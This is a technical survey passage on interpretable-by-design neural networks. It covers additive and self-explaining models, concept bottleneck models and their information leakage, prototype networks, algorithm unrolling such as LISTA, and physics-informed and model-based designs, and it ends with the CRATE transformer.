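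Real data often contain sudden jumps, and standard networks learned curves that were too smooth to fit them. Agarwal and colleagues added a new kind of neuron, h(x) = σ(e^w·(x − b)), where σ is the usual non-linear function. Small weights can then produce steep slopes, with w = 4 giving a slope of about 55. Such neurons can easily fit noise, so the team regularised them heavily and trained several models at once. Plotting all the models' curves together, with the density of the data behind them, shows where the curves differ. In a data set of intensive-care patients, they differed most over ranges with only a few patients.

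The design forbids any effect of one input that depends on another. In a model of Californian house prices, the curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles. But it adds the same amount to every house on that longitude, including those hundreds of kilometres from either city. As in the x1·x2 example, terms for pairs of inputs fix this:

F(x) = f0 + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

A term that combines latitude and longitude can be drawn as a map, so it remains readable. Gao and colleagues note that fitting pairs takes much more computing and data, and that explainable boosting machines, which build the same kind of sum from decision trees, were developed partly to reduce these requirements.

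Agarwal and colleagues say in a footnote that additive models are interpretable only if their inputs are. Nobody can learn anything about a photograph from a curve for the brightness of one pixel. For images and text, the model has to sum over features that a network computes first.

### Coefficients that change with the input

Self-explaining neural networks, which David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed in 2018, learn both the terms and their weights:

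f(x) = φ0 + Σ α_i(x)·h_i(x)

One network computes the concepts h_i(x), and another computes their relevances α_i(x). The last step multiplies each concept by its relevance and adds the products. For any input, the reader gets a short list of concepts and the contribution of each.

The list would mean little without a further constraint, because a flexible enough α_i could determine the output by itself while h_i stayed constant. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025), training therefore pushes the relevances towards the gradient of the output, so that α_i is roughly the rate at which the output changes with concept i. The match can't be exact everywhere for most useful functions, because doubling every concept value would then have to double the output (leaving φ0 aside). Even the simple product x1·x2 quadruples when both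 values double. The constraint is a penalty that training trades off against accuracy, and the relevances are best treated as local.

Nobody has to name the concepts in advance. The network is trained only to find concepts that capture relevant information, overlap little and make sense to people, for instance through typical examples. This saves a lot of labelling, but the concepts may not be the ones practitioners use. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used linear probes to try to recover ten clinical properties of knee X-rays from a self-explaining network. The average error was 0.68, the same as for an ordinary network, compared with 0.53 for a network trained on those properties.

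B-cos networks, which Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2022, change the layers themselves. Instead of a weighted sum, each neuron computes

‖x‖ · |cos(x, ŵ)|^B · sgn(cos(x, ŵ))

where ŵ is the neuron's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and cos(x, ŵ) is the cosine of the angle between input and weights. With B = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum. With B = 2, a weight vector at 60 degrees to the input produces a quarter of the maximum output instead of half. A neuron can therefore respond strongly only if its weights point in nearly the same direction as its input, and training moves them that way. This makes the weights look like the evidence they respond to.

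The formula also equals |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1) times the ordinary product ŵ·x. For a given input, the first factor is a number, so each layer acts as a matrix, and a stack of layers multiplies out to a single matrix. The inputs' contributions therefore add up exactly to the output, but removing an input can change the output by a different amount than its contribution. For example, let ŵ = (1, 0), B = 2 and x = (1, 1). The output is 0.71, all of it credited to the first input. Although the second input's contribution is zero, setting that input to zero raises the output to 1, because x then lines up with the weights.

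### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

An additive model sums curves once. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) sums them, passes each sum through another curve and adds again:

f(x) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p) ), with q running from 1 to 2n + 1 for n inputs

A KAN learns a curve for each connection, where an ordinary network learns a single number. The curve is usually a spline (a smooth chain of short polynomial pieces), and the neurons only add. A second layer of curves, applied to these sums, lets the network represent interactions between inputs, which an additive model cannot represent. For example, x1·x2 = (x1 + x2)²/4 − (x1 − x2)²/4, so the product needs only straight lines in the first layer and parabolas in the second.

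The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem guarantees that every continuous function on a bounded region can be written in the form above, but not that the curves will be smooth enough to read. A reader can plot each curve, and in favourable cases researchers can prune the network and replace the remaining curves with known functions to get a short formula. But with ten inputs, the full expression has 210 inner curves and 21 outer ones. An inner curve also has no fixed meaning, because its effect on the output depends on the outer curve and on the other terms in the same sum.

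KANs have not scaled well so far. Gao and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Hou and colleagues, who found that KANs often need considerably more computation than standard networks, train less stably and perform worse as the model or the number of inputs grows. They are therefore best suited to problems with a few inputs and a plausible formula to find, where a person also has some chance of reading all the curves.

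### The concept bottleneck

If practitioners already have a vocabulary of concepts, a designer can require the network to use it. Koh and colleagues split a network into two parts, y = f(g(x)). The first part, g, turns an image into k numbers, one for each named concept, and f computes the answer from those numbers alone. An existing architecture is easy to convert by resizing one layer to k neurons and adding a loss that trains each neuron to match its concept. People have to label the concepts in the training images, but not in new ones. Researchers had built similar models for faces and animals in 2009, but end-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate.

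Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. L_Y is the loss on the answer, and L_C is the loss on the concepts.

- Independent: g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict y from the true concepts c, by minimising L_Y(f(c), y).
- Sequential: g comes first, and f then learns from its predictions, by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint: both learn together, by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c).

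A small λ makes the joint model nearly an ordinary network, and a very large one makes it behave like the sequential model.

They tested the design on two tasks. One used 36,369 knee X-rays, each graded from 0 to 3 for arthritis and labelled with ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as a black wing. In a third test, they pasted the birds onto backgrounds that matched the species during training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing.

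| Training | Knee grade, root mean square error | Bird species, error | Bird species with shuffled backgrounds, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. The advantage with shuffled backgrounds makes sense because many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept isn't tied to a single background. Koh and colleagues don't expect the same benefit from an arbitrary set of concepts.

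The bottleneck shows a reader k scores for each image. For the birds, f was a single linear layer, so its weights also show how much each attribute counts for each species. For the X-rays, f was a small three-layer network, which is also opaque, although it has only ten inputs to vary. In both cases g remained a large, ordinary image network, so the design explains how the answer follows from the concepts but not how g gets the concepts from the pixels.

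### Correcting a concept

The split also lets a person change the model's answer by correcting a predicted concept. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she corrects its predicted value and f recomputes the grade. Replacing two of the ten concepts with their true values cut the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped on the bird task, but a large gain required several, partly because Koh and colleagues chose the attributes to correct at random.

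The independent model benefited most when all ten X-ray concepts were replaced with their true values, because its f had been trained on true values. Without corrections, it was slightly worse than the others, because f then received predicted values, which it had never seen in training. Corrections can fail completely in a jointly trained model. With λ = 0.01 on the X-rays, inserting the true concepts slightly increased the error. So even when a layer's neurons have the right labels, the network may not use them as those labels suggest.

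The correction experiments also relied on the optimistic assumption that an expert never misjudges a concept. For the bird images, every member of a species was given the same attributes by majority vote, and an attribute was corrected only if that part of the bird was visible.

### Leakage

The bottleneck lets information reach f only through the k numbers, but it does not by itself limit what information those numbers carry. "Black wing" is a yes or a no, but its score can be any value between 0 and 1, so a network could give crows 0.91 and blackbirds 0.97. Both scores count as a correct yes, but f can use the difference to tell the two species apart, which researchers call leakage.

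In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) shrank the bottleneck to a single concept. Predicting a knee's grade from the true value of one clinical property gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the property. Jointly trained models with the same single concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. The single number therefore carried most of the network's information about the grade, which was more than the property's true value provides. Independently and sequentially trained models had errors close to those from the true value.

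Margeloiu and colleagues also used heat maps to see which pixels affected each concept. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the one for "leg colour" missed the leg, even in independently trained models. This is weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, the heat maps may be at fault. The labels may also explain the result. If every crow in the data has black wings by definition, a network can predict "black wing" correctly by recognising a crow from its beak.

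*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reports leakage even when the concepts are trained separately, which had seemed to prevent it. Mahinpei and colleagues removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a network on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts are false for every remaining image, so their true values carry no information about whether a digit is odd or even. But a second network, trained afterwards on the two concept scores, classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

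Concept scores leak information beyond the concept itself because each score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, which also indicates roughly where the image lies among the others. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the digit images vary, and position along that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Training does not have to encourage this leakage. Concepts defined by random, meaningless boundaries also leaked, and they leaked more as their number grew.

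Mahinpei and colleagues also tried two repairs that did not work. In a toy task, the model had to predict whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. A joint model still reached an AUC of 0.999 (a measure of ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), although the two true concepts allow only 0.875. Adding a free neuron for the missing concept did not keep the named concepts free of extra information, and the neuron did not reliably represent the missing concept. Removing correlations between the concept representations also failed, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other.

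In practice, leakage matters most when somebody corrects a concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. If the score for tumour grade also encodes some information about spread, a doctor who corrects the grade erases that information, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to grade.

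### Repairs

The simplest repair is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 before f receives it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that, on artificial tasks whose concepts carry no information about the answer, unrounded scores reached high accuracy and rounding brought it back to about 50%. Parisini and colleagues go further, saying that independently trained models with rounded concepts have no leakage by construction. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts still captured a good deal about the digit images. The two groups are measuring different things, since rounded scores can together describe an image in detail even when each one contains only its own yes or no.

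Parisini and colleagues define leakage by that excess. They measure it with mutual information, I(a; b), the amount that knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. A concept score ĉ_i leaks information about the task if I(ĉ_i; y) is larger than I(c_i; y), where c_i is the true concept. It leaks information about another concept if the two concepts' scores have higher mutual information than the true concepts do. Accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. Pairs of models with nearly identical concept and task accuracy responded differently to corrections, and their leakage scores differed too. Across eight test settings, the correlation between task leakage and poor response to corrections ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

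They then varied the design to find out what causes leakage. Four things increased it:

- too little weight λ on the concepts, although leakage never fell to zero in models with unrounded scores, however large λ became
- a representation with more room than the concept needs, such as an unbounded score for a yes-or-no property
- missing concepts, which increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons
- an f too simple for the task, such as a linear layer where the true rule is non-linear, which increased it in 7 of 9

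The last cause is a problem for designers because a linear f, the most readable choice, may be unable to express the rule. Training then encodes the missing part in the concept scores, where nobody can read it.

Mutual information is hard to estimate, so leakage scores should be interpreted with some caution. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) proposed another leakage measure based on mutual information and found that its stability depended on the classifier used for the estimate. They validated the measure mainly on synthetic data.

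Other researchers instead let each concept carry more information. In a concept embedding model, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed in 2022, each concept has two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". The model blends them according to the predicted probability p, as p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻, and passes the result to f. Correcting the concept means setting p to 1 or 0. Accuracy often matches that of an ordinary network. Gao and colleagues say the design preserves the bottleneck's clear attribution. Parisini and colleagues disagree, and their measurements support them. The vectors carried extra information about the task at every setting they tried, and also carried information about the other concepts. They think such models may be unsuitable for high-risk uses. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) agrees with them. It treats rounding as an improvised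 version of a more general principle, the information bottleneck, under which a representation should keep everything about its concept (sufficiency) and nothing else (minimality).

### Can leakage be harmless?

By 2026, the goal of eliminating leakage, meaning information beyond the listed concepts, was in dispute. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that a concept list is almost never complete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts has to be inaccurate. He considers leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the concepts miss and each concept's own information stays in the part of the representation that changes when someone corrects that concept.

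To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss, L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y), in which every named concept is set to its true value while everything else in the bottleneck stays as computed. The term penalizes errors that remain after a full correction, which pushes f to use the concepts where people will edit them.

He tested this on the birds, using only 22 concepts. An independent bottleneck, which leaks very little, got 47.6% of species right. A model with the same 22 concepts, 500 extra unlabelled numbers and the new loss got 73.3%. It predicted the concepts almost as well as the independent bottleneck and improved when he corrected them. He also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two independent bottlenecks that differed only in their random seed (4.5). Without the new loss, the average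 was 2.0.

The experiment answers one objection to leakage well by showing that corrections can work in a leaky model. Several earlier leaky designs stopped responding to corrections when concepts were missing, so the training loss is a useful fix. The comparison of weights is less convincing, because 500 small weights can have a large combined effect even when five large ones agree. Most of the 26-point gain in accuracy must come from information that the 22 concepts don't contain, and someone who reads only the concept scores can't tell which answers depended on it.

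Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict bottleneck with incomplete concepts also explains only part of the task, and is less accurate. But the displayed scores still fully explain the model's answer, even when it is wrong, because the answer depends only on them. Which design is better depends on whether the user wants to steer the model or check why it gave an answer, and his evidence is about steering.

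### Classifying by stored examples

Prototype networks need no list of concepts. In the best-known one, ProtoPNet, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a classifier that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. An ordinary convolutional network first turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, one for each patch. The model stores prototypes p_j, vectors of the same length, with ten for each of the 200 bird species. Its score for prototype j is

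s_j = max over patches z of log( (‖z − p_j‖² + 1) / (‖z − p_j‖² + ε) )

where ε is a small positive constant. The score is near zero if no patch is close to the prototype and large if one is. A last layer multiplies the scores by weights and adds them to give each species its total.

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes, using one extra loss term to draw patches towards prototypes of their own species and another to push them away from those of other species. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of its species, so that the model can explain a prediction by displaying the part of a real photograph that each prototype corresponds to. The third adjusts only the last layer and drives the weights between a species and other species' prototypes towards zero, which discourages reasoning such as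 "it is this species because it doesn't look like that one".

Chen and colleagues show how the network classifies a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The model compares all 49 patches of the photograph with each woodpecker prototype. A prototype taken from a woodpecker's head best matches the head in the photograph, with a score of 6.499, and one taken from a wing best matches the wing, with a score of 4.392. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.0015 and 0.0125. With both weights at their starting value of 1, the two prototypes add 10.891 points to the total for "red-bellied woodpecker". The model does the same for the remaining prototypes and species, and the red-bellied woodpecker gets the highest total. A user can see each pair of matched image parts, their score and how the scores add up.

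The design uses only resemblance to stored parts as evidence. Across six convolutional networks, adding prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points and raised it in two. The design also needed no labels for parts such as heads or wings. But as Wickramanayake and colleagues point out, Chen and colleagues did not measure how understandable the prototypes were.

### When similar vectors come from dissimilar pictures

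The model measures how similar two patches are by the distance between vectors that an opaque network produced. Users who see the displayed pairs of pictures may still assume that the model finds the patches similar for the reasons a person would. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this assumption in both directions, using three ProtoPNets built on different convolutional networks.

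They first looked for patches that the model scores as similar but people don't see as similar. They changed the pixels in an image of a correctly classified bird by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, too little for anyone to notice, so that a prototype of a head would match somewhere else. In one case, the prototype then matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head. The predicted species was still correct, so a user who checked only the predictions would not have noticed the change.

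This required deliberate tampering, which someone deploying a model might consider unlikely, but the reverse test did not. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen when images come from different sources. When they replaced compressed test photographs of those species with the uncompressed originals, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although people can barely see the difference. The model had apparently learned to treat traces of compression as a sign of the species, while its explanation showed a picture of a bird's head.

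Neither result changes the fact that the scores add up to the total and the prototypes come from the training images shown. The explanation fails when the user looks at two pictures and infers what they have in common. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on tampered images or on more varied ones made the similarities more robust but reduced accuracy somewhat. They worry most about medical images. Almost anyone can see that a stomach is not a head, but a doctor who hopes to learn about a disease from the model's prototypes may have no way to notice a false match.

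## How are networks built from known algorithms and physical laws?

A prototype network adds up its scores transparently, but it computes the vectors behind them with an ordinary convolutional network. When people already have an algorithm or equation for a task, a designer can go further and give every layer a known purpose. Signal processing has many such tasks, including sharpening photographs and reconstructing medical scans, and most of the methods below come from that field.

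### Turning an algorithm into layers

The standard example is sparse coding. Given a signal y, such as a small patch of a photograph, and a matrix D whose columns are basic patterns (the dictionary), the task is to find coefficients x, most of them zero, for which D·x is close to y. The usual approach minimises

½‖y − D·x‖² + λ·Σ|x_i|

where λ sets how strongly to favour small and zero coefficients over a close match. ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, does this by repeating two operations. A gradient step changes x to improve the match, and a soft threshold then moves every coefficient towards zero by an amount θ, stopping at zero:

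x_{k+1} = T_θ( x_k + (1/L)·Dᵀ(y − D·x_k) ), with T_θ(v) = sign(v)·max(|v| − θ, 0)

The step size is 1/L and the threshold is θ = λ/L. L has to exceed the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, so that the steps don't overshoot. Multiplying out the bracket gives

x_{k+1} = T_θ( W_e·y + W_t·x_k ), with W_e = (1/L)·Dᵀ and W_t = I − (1/L)·DᵀD

This is a neural network layer, with the soft threshold as its non-linear function. Ten steps of ISTA are therefore a ten-layer network whose weights are calculated rather than trained. In *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, Gregor and LeCun (2010) kept the structure but trained W_e, W_t and the thresholds. They ran a conventional algorithm to convergence on many image patches, then trained a network with only a few layers to reproduce the algorithm's answers. They called the result LISTA, for learned ISTA. Researchers now call the general technique unrolling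 or unfolding.

The matrix W_t lets coefficients compete. If the dictionary contains two nearly identical edges, a single layer, which is also how a sparse autoencoder computes its features, responds to such an edge with both. The better match can then suppress the other through W_t in the next step. On patches of 10 × 10 pixels with 400 patterns, the squared error was 4.82 for a single layer, 2.45 after one LISTA iteration, and 1.62 after seven. FISTA, an accelerated version of ISTA with calculated weights, needed 35 iterations to match one iteration of LISTA.

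### What the learned numbers still mean

With one coefficient and one pattern, the task could be to minimise ½(3 − x)² + |x|, for which the exact answer is x = 2. A step size of 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.5. Starting from x = 0, the gradient step gives 1.5 and the threshold reduces it to 1. The next values are 1.5 and 1.75, and each further iteration halves the remaining distance to 2. A trained layer with a step size of 1 and a threshold of 1 reaches 2 in one iteration, because the gradient step gives 3 and the threshold reduces it to 2.

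Both learned numbers have kept their meaning. The step is the share of the remaining mismatch that the layer corrects, and the threshold divided by the step is still the penalty λ = 1. But training on this one example could have found other values. Starting from zero, the layer outputs three times the step minus the threshold, and many pairs of values make that equal to 2, such as a step of 2/3 and a threshold of 0.

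| Input y | Exact answer | Step 1, threshold 1 | Step 2/3, threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The layer in the last column has no sparsity penalty. It gives the right answer for y = 3 only because it is applied once. Applying it again gives 2.67 and then 2.89, approaching 3, which is the answer to a different problem. Including y = 5 in the training data would have ruled out this layer's step and threshold, since only a step of 1 and a threshold of 1 fit both examples.

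Gregor and LeCun accepted this kind of limitation. They wanted good answers only for inputs like the training data, and they warned that the network is not guaranteed to converge if it runs for more steps than it was trained for. The weights in the full LISTA are also less constrained than in the example. ISTA calculates W_e and W_t from the same dictionary, but training can change each separately, so there may no longer be a dictionary that fits both.

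Later theory suggests that good solutions don't use much of this freedom. In the survey *Algorithm Unrolling*, Monga, Li and Eldar (2019) report that the best weights for LISTA approach a fixed relation to each other in deeper layers. *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (2018) gives conditions under which the error shrinks by a constant factor per layer, which is faster than ISTA generally converges. According to *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026), a network's parameters must satisfy certain conditions for it to work on every sparse vector, not only those resembling the training data.

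Designers can also build the relation into the network. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) compares LISTA with variants that learn fewer parameters. For the 400 patterns above, LISTA's W_e and W_t together have 200,000 entries per layer if every layer has its own. One variant shares a single matrix across all layers, scaled by a learned factor in each. The smallest learns only a step size and a threshold for each layer, and a person can compare both with the values ISTA would have used.

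### How much of an algorithm to train

*Model-Based Deep Learning* (Shlezinger, Eldar and Boyd, 2022) places classical algorithms, which have a few task-specific parameters, at one end of a range and black-box networks, which have a great many generic ones, at the other. It describes three strategies in between, and the Kalman filter is a convenient example for comparing them.

A Kalman filter tracks something it can't observe directly, such as the true position of a vehicle with a noisy sensor. At each moment it predicts the position from a model of the motion, then computes

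new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − predicted measurement)

If the prediction is 10, the sensor reads 12 and the gain is 0.25, the new estimate is 10.5. The right gain depends on how noisy the sensor and the motion are, and engineers often set those noise levels by hand.

- A learned optimiser leaves the algorithm as it is and trains only the settings people used to choose by hand. Here these are the noise levels, from which the filter calculates the gain as before.
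- An unrolled network fixes the number of steps and gives each step its own trained settings, or its own matrices, as in LISTA.
- A network-aided algorithm hands one calculation to a neural network. KalmanNet, for example, takes the gain from a small recurrent network and leaves the rest of the filter alone.

A user of KalmanNet can read the prediction, the measurement and the gain at any moment and check the correction with a calculator, but can't tell why the network produced that gain. "Plug-and-play" image reconstruction is also only partly transparent. A denoising network makes the image look natural, while an ordinary formula keeps it consistent with the measurements. Because the denoiser doesn't depend on the measuring device, engineers can train it separately and reuse it.

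Network-aided algorithms suit problems where people know the structure but not all the numerical values. *Model-Based Machine Learning for Communications* (Shlezinger, Farsad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a radio receiver. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most likely sequence of transmitted symbols, but it requires the probability of each received signal given each possible transmission. A network can estimate only this probability from examples. This is much easier than learning to decode whole messages, so a fairly simple network and a small training set are enough.

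### Equations with a missing term

Scientists are often in a similar position. They know part of the law that governs a system, and they have measurements that reflect all of it. The classic model of prey x and predators y is

dx/dt = a·x − b·x·y, dy/dt = c·x·y − d·y

Prey multiply at rate a, predators die at rate d, and the product x·y counts encounters between them. Suppose an ecologist knows a and d but not how the species interact. She can write

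dx/dt = a·x + N1(x, y), dy/dt = −d·y + N2(x, y)

where N1 and N2 are outputs of a small neural network. In 2020, Christopher Rackauckas and colleagues named models of this kind universal differential equations. To train one, a numerical solver simulates both populations from a starting point, the loss compares the simulation with the recorded numbers, and gradients passed back through the solver adjust the network. The known terms stay fixed.

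The network is opaque, but it has only two inputs, and its output has a unit and a meaning. If a = 1, x = 10 and N1 = −5, then reproduction adds 10 prey per unit of time and the interaction removes 5. The ecologist can plot N1 over the range of x and y, or search for a short formula that reproduces it from candidate terms such as x, y, x² and x·y. Rackauckas and colleagues used this search to recover the missing products from simulated data. The formula can then replace the network, which makes the whole equation transparent.

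This reading depends on knowing a. If training also sets a, a = 1.2 with N1 = −7 gives the same total at that point, and the network can adjust N1 by 0.2·x everywhere in the same way. The simulations would be identical, but the "interaction" would include some of the births. The data also limit what the network can learn. In the classic model both populations repeat the same cycle, so a longer record contains no new combinations of x and y. Away from that cycle, the values of N1 come mostly from the network's tendency towards smooth curves.

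Physics-informed neural networks, which Maziar Raissi, Paris Perdikaris and George Karniadakis described in 2019, use the same laws differently. Here an ordinary network takes the time t and outputs both populations directly, as x̂(t) and ŷ(t). Its loss adds a penalty for breaking the law at a set of chosen times:

Σ (error on the data)² + μ·Σ (dx̂/dt − a·x̂ + b·x̂·ŷ)² + (the same for ŷ)

The law appears only in this loss. After training, nobody could find it in the layers, and deleting the penalty would not change any output. By the test of the computation path, this is an opaque network with a constraint on its behaviour, much like the networks that training pushes to resemble a decision tree. The penalty also keeps violations of the law small but does not rule them out, especially between the chosen times. If b is unknown, training can estimate it along with the weights, and b is then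 the one readable number.

The choice matters most when the ecologist wants predictions for new conditions. A basic physics-informed network has learned a single population trajectory from one starting point. The universal differential equation is a rule for how populations change, so she can run it from other starting populations or with a different value of *a*, and she knows which part of the prediction depends on the network.

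### Gains in accuracy, speed and data

Most engineers who use these designs want better results with fewer resources, and they have achieved this in several fields. Shlezinger and colleagues report a test of tracking the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system with three variables, from 3,000 noisy observations. Errors are in decibels, where lower is better and a difference of 3 dB is a factor of two in squared error.

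| Method | Error (dB) | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Extended Kalman filter | −6.4 | 5.4 |
| Particle filter | −5.3 | 62.9 |
| KalmanNet | −11.3 | 4.7 |
| Recurrent network alone | 17.4 | 2.3 |

KalmanNet's squared error was about a third of the best classical filter's. The recurrent network, which had no filter around it, was the fastest method, but its error was about 700 times KalmanNet's, making its estimates useless. The comparison uses only one black-box design, so it doesn't show that every generic network would do this badly.

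Monga and colleagues describe ADMM-CSNet, which unrolls a standard optimisation algorithm for magnetic resonance scans. It matched the accuracy of conventional iterative methods with 10% fewer measurements and ran about 40 times faster. With a fifth of the usual measurements, it beat the best deep networks of the time by around 3 dB. For ultrasound, Shlezinger and colleagues report a 10-layer unrolled network that separates blood flow from background clutter. After training on 4,800 images, it needed only a few layers to reach an accuracy that the iterative algorithm fast ISTA did not come close to in 50 iterations.

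Claims that these networks need less training data are stronger than the evidence for them. *Comprehensive Review of Deep Unfolding Techniques for Next-Generation Wireless Communication Systems* (Deka, Deka and colleagues, 2025) says that unrolled networks train faster and on smaller data sets than conventional ones. The reasoning is sound, because the structure already contains much of what a generic network would have to learn. The 2021 chapter on communications makes the same comparison but adds that unrolled networks still have many parameters and often need large data sets. The evidence is better for network-aided designs. In a test on radio signals, a network trained on 5,000 labelled samples supplied a decoding algorithm with the probabilities it lacked, and the algorithm performed nearly as well as it did with full knowledge of the channel.

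### Do trained layers still take the algorithm's steps?

Monga and colleagues describe a trained unrolled network as a "parameter optimized algorithm" and base its interpretability on that description. Shlezinger and colleagues likewise say that the layers pass along an estimate of the answer, which each layer refines. Both descriptions are true of the network's structure before training, but researchers must test whether they still hold for the learned weights.

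The usual training loss for an unrolled network scores only the output of the last layer, so an early layer can move away from the answer as long as later layers make up for it. Shlezinger and colleagues attribute part of the gain in accuracy to this freedom. It lets the trained network compensate when the engineer's model of the problem is slightly wrong, and they suggest regarding each layer as a step on a different objective. The network can then be more accurate than the original algorithm because it is no longer solving the same problem. But if it benefits fully from this freedom, its weights can't also be read as the quantities in the original equations.

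Unlike most networks, though, an unrolled network has a written objective that anyone can evaluate after every layer for a given input. In the earlier example, ISTA's estimates of 1, 1.5 and 1.75 lower ½(3 − x)² + |x| from 3 to 2.63 and 2.53, towards a minimum of 2.5. With the faulty layer, which has a step of 2/3 and no threshold, the objective reaches 2.5 at once but then rises to 2.72 and 2.90 as the layer repeats. An increase like this means that the layer is not doing what it is described as doing, though the answer isn't always worse, because the true goal may differ from the written objective.

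Designers can also require descent during training. *Robust Stochastically-Descending Unrolled Networks* (2023) constrains each layer to reduce, on average, the size of the objective's gradient, which is zero at a smooth minimum. The constraints hold only with a certain probability on new inputs. If each layer satisfies its constraint with probability 0.95, and the layers are independent, every layer does so about 60% of the time in a ten-layer network and about 36% in a twenty-layer network.

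A network can still reach a good answer if its layers occasionally fail to improve the solution. *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (2026) shows that later layers shrink the errors of earlier ones, so the total effect of these errors stays bounded however deep the network is. For instance, if a failure at layer 3 adds 1 to the distance from the optimum and each of the next seven layers halves that distance, less than 0.01 of the failure remains at layer 10. This guarantee is good for someone who needs a reliable answer but weaker for someone reading the network layer by layer, because it concerns averages over inputs like those in training. Any particular layer may still make the solution worse on a particular input, which the reader can check by computing the objective.

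### A transformer derived from an objective

All these designs start from a known problem. CRATE, the coding rate transformer, applies unrolling to general image and text models, where there is no such problem. In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) defined what a good internal representation should look like and derived layers that move the representation towards it. Their earlier attempt, ReduNet, resembled a convolutional network but did not perform competitively on large tasks.

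Let Z be the matrix of N token vectors in a layer, each with d entries. The coding rate

R(Z) = ½·log det( I + (d/(Nε²))·ZᵀZ )

is roughly the amount of information needed to record the tokens to within a precision ε. It is large when they spread out in many directions. The objective, called sparse rate reduction, is to maximise

R(Z) − R^c(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀

R^c adds up the coding rates of the tokens after projecting them onto K low-dimensional subspaces, with directions U_1 to U_K, and ‖Z‖₀ counts the non-zero entries. Tokens should therefore differ widely as a whole, lie compactly within a few subspaces and use few non-zero numbers. Each layer takes one step on R^c and one on the rest. Leaving out some constants, the steps are

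Z′ = Z + Σ_k U_k·(U_kᵀZ)·softmax( (U_kᵀZ)ᵀ(U_kᵀZ) )

Z_next = ReLU( Z′ + η·Dᵀ(Z′ − D·Z′) − ηλ )

The upper line has the form of attention with K heads, except that queries, keys and values are all the same projection U_kᵀZ. The lower line replaces the MLP and is a step of ISTA with a learned dictionary D, using ReLU because the coefficients must be nonnegative. Sharing matrices like this reduces the layer to about 3d² weights, compared with about 12d² in a standard transformer layer. The 3d² includes an additional trained matrix that CRATE uses in practice to recombine the heads.

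Yu and colleagues call the design "mathematically fully interpretable" and report that trained networks compress and sparsify their tokens. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, checked the derivation and found that the attention step, in its simplest form, raises R^c, which it is meant to lower. R^c rose at every step when they stacked 12 such steps with random subspaces and no ISTA steps between them.

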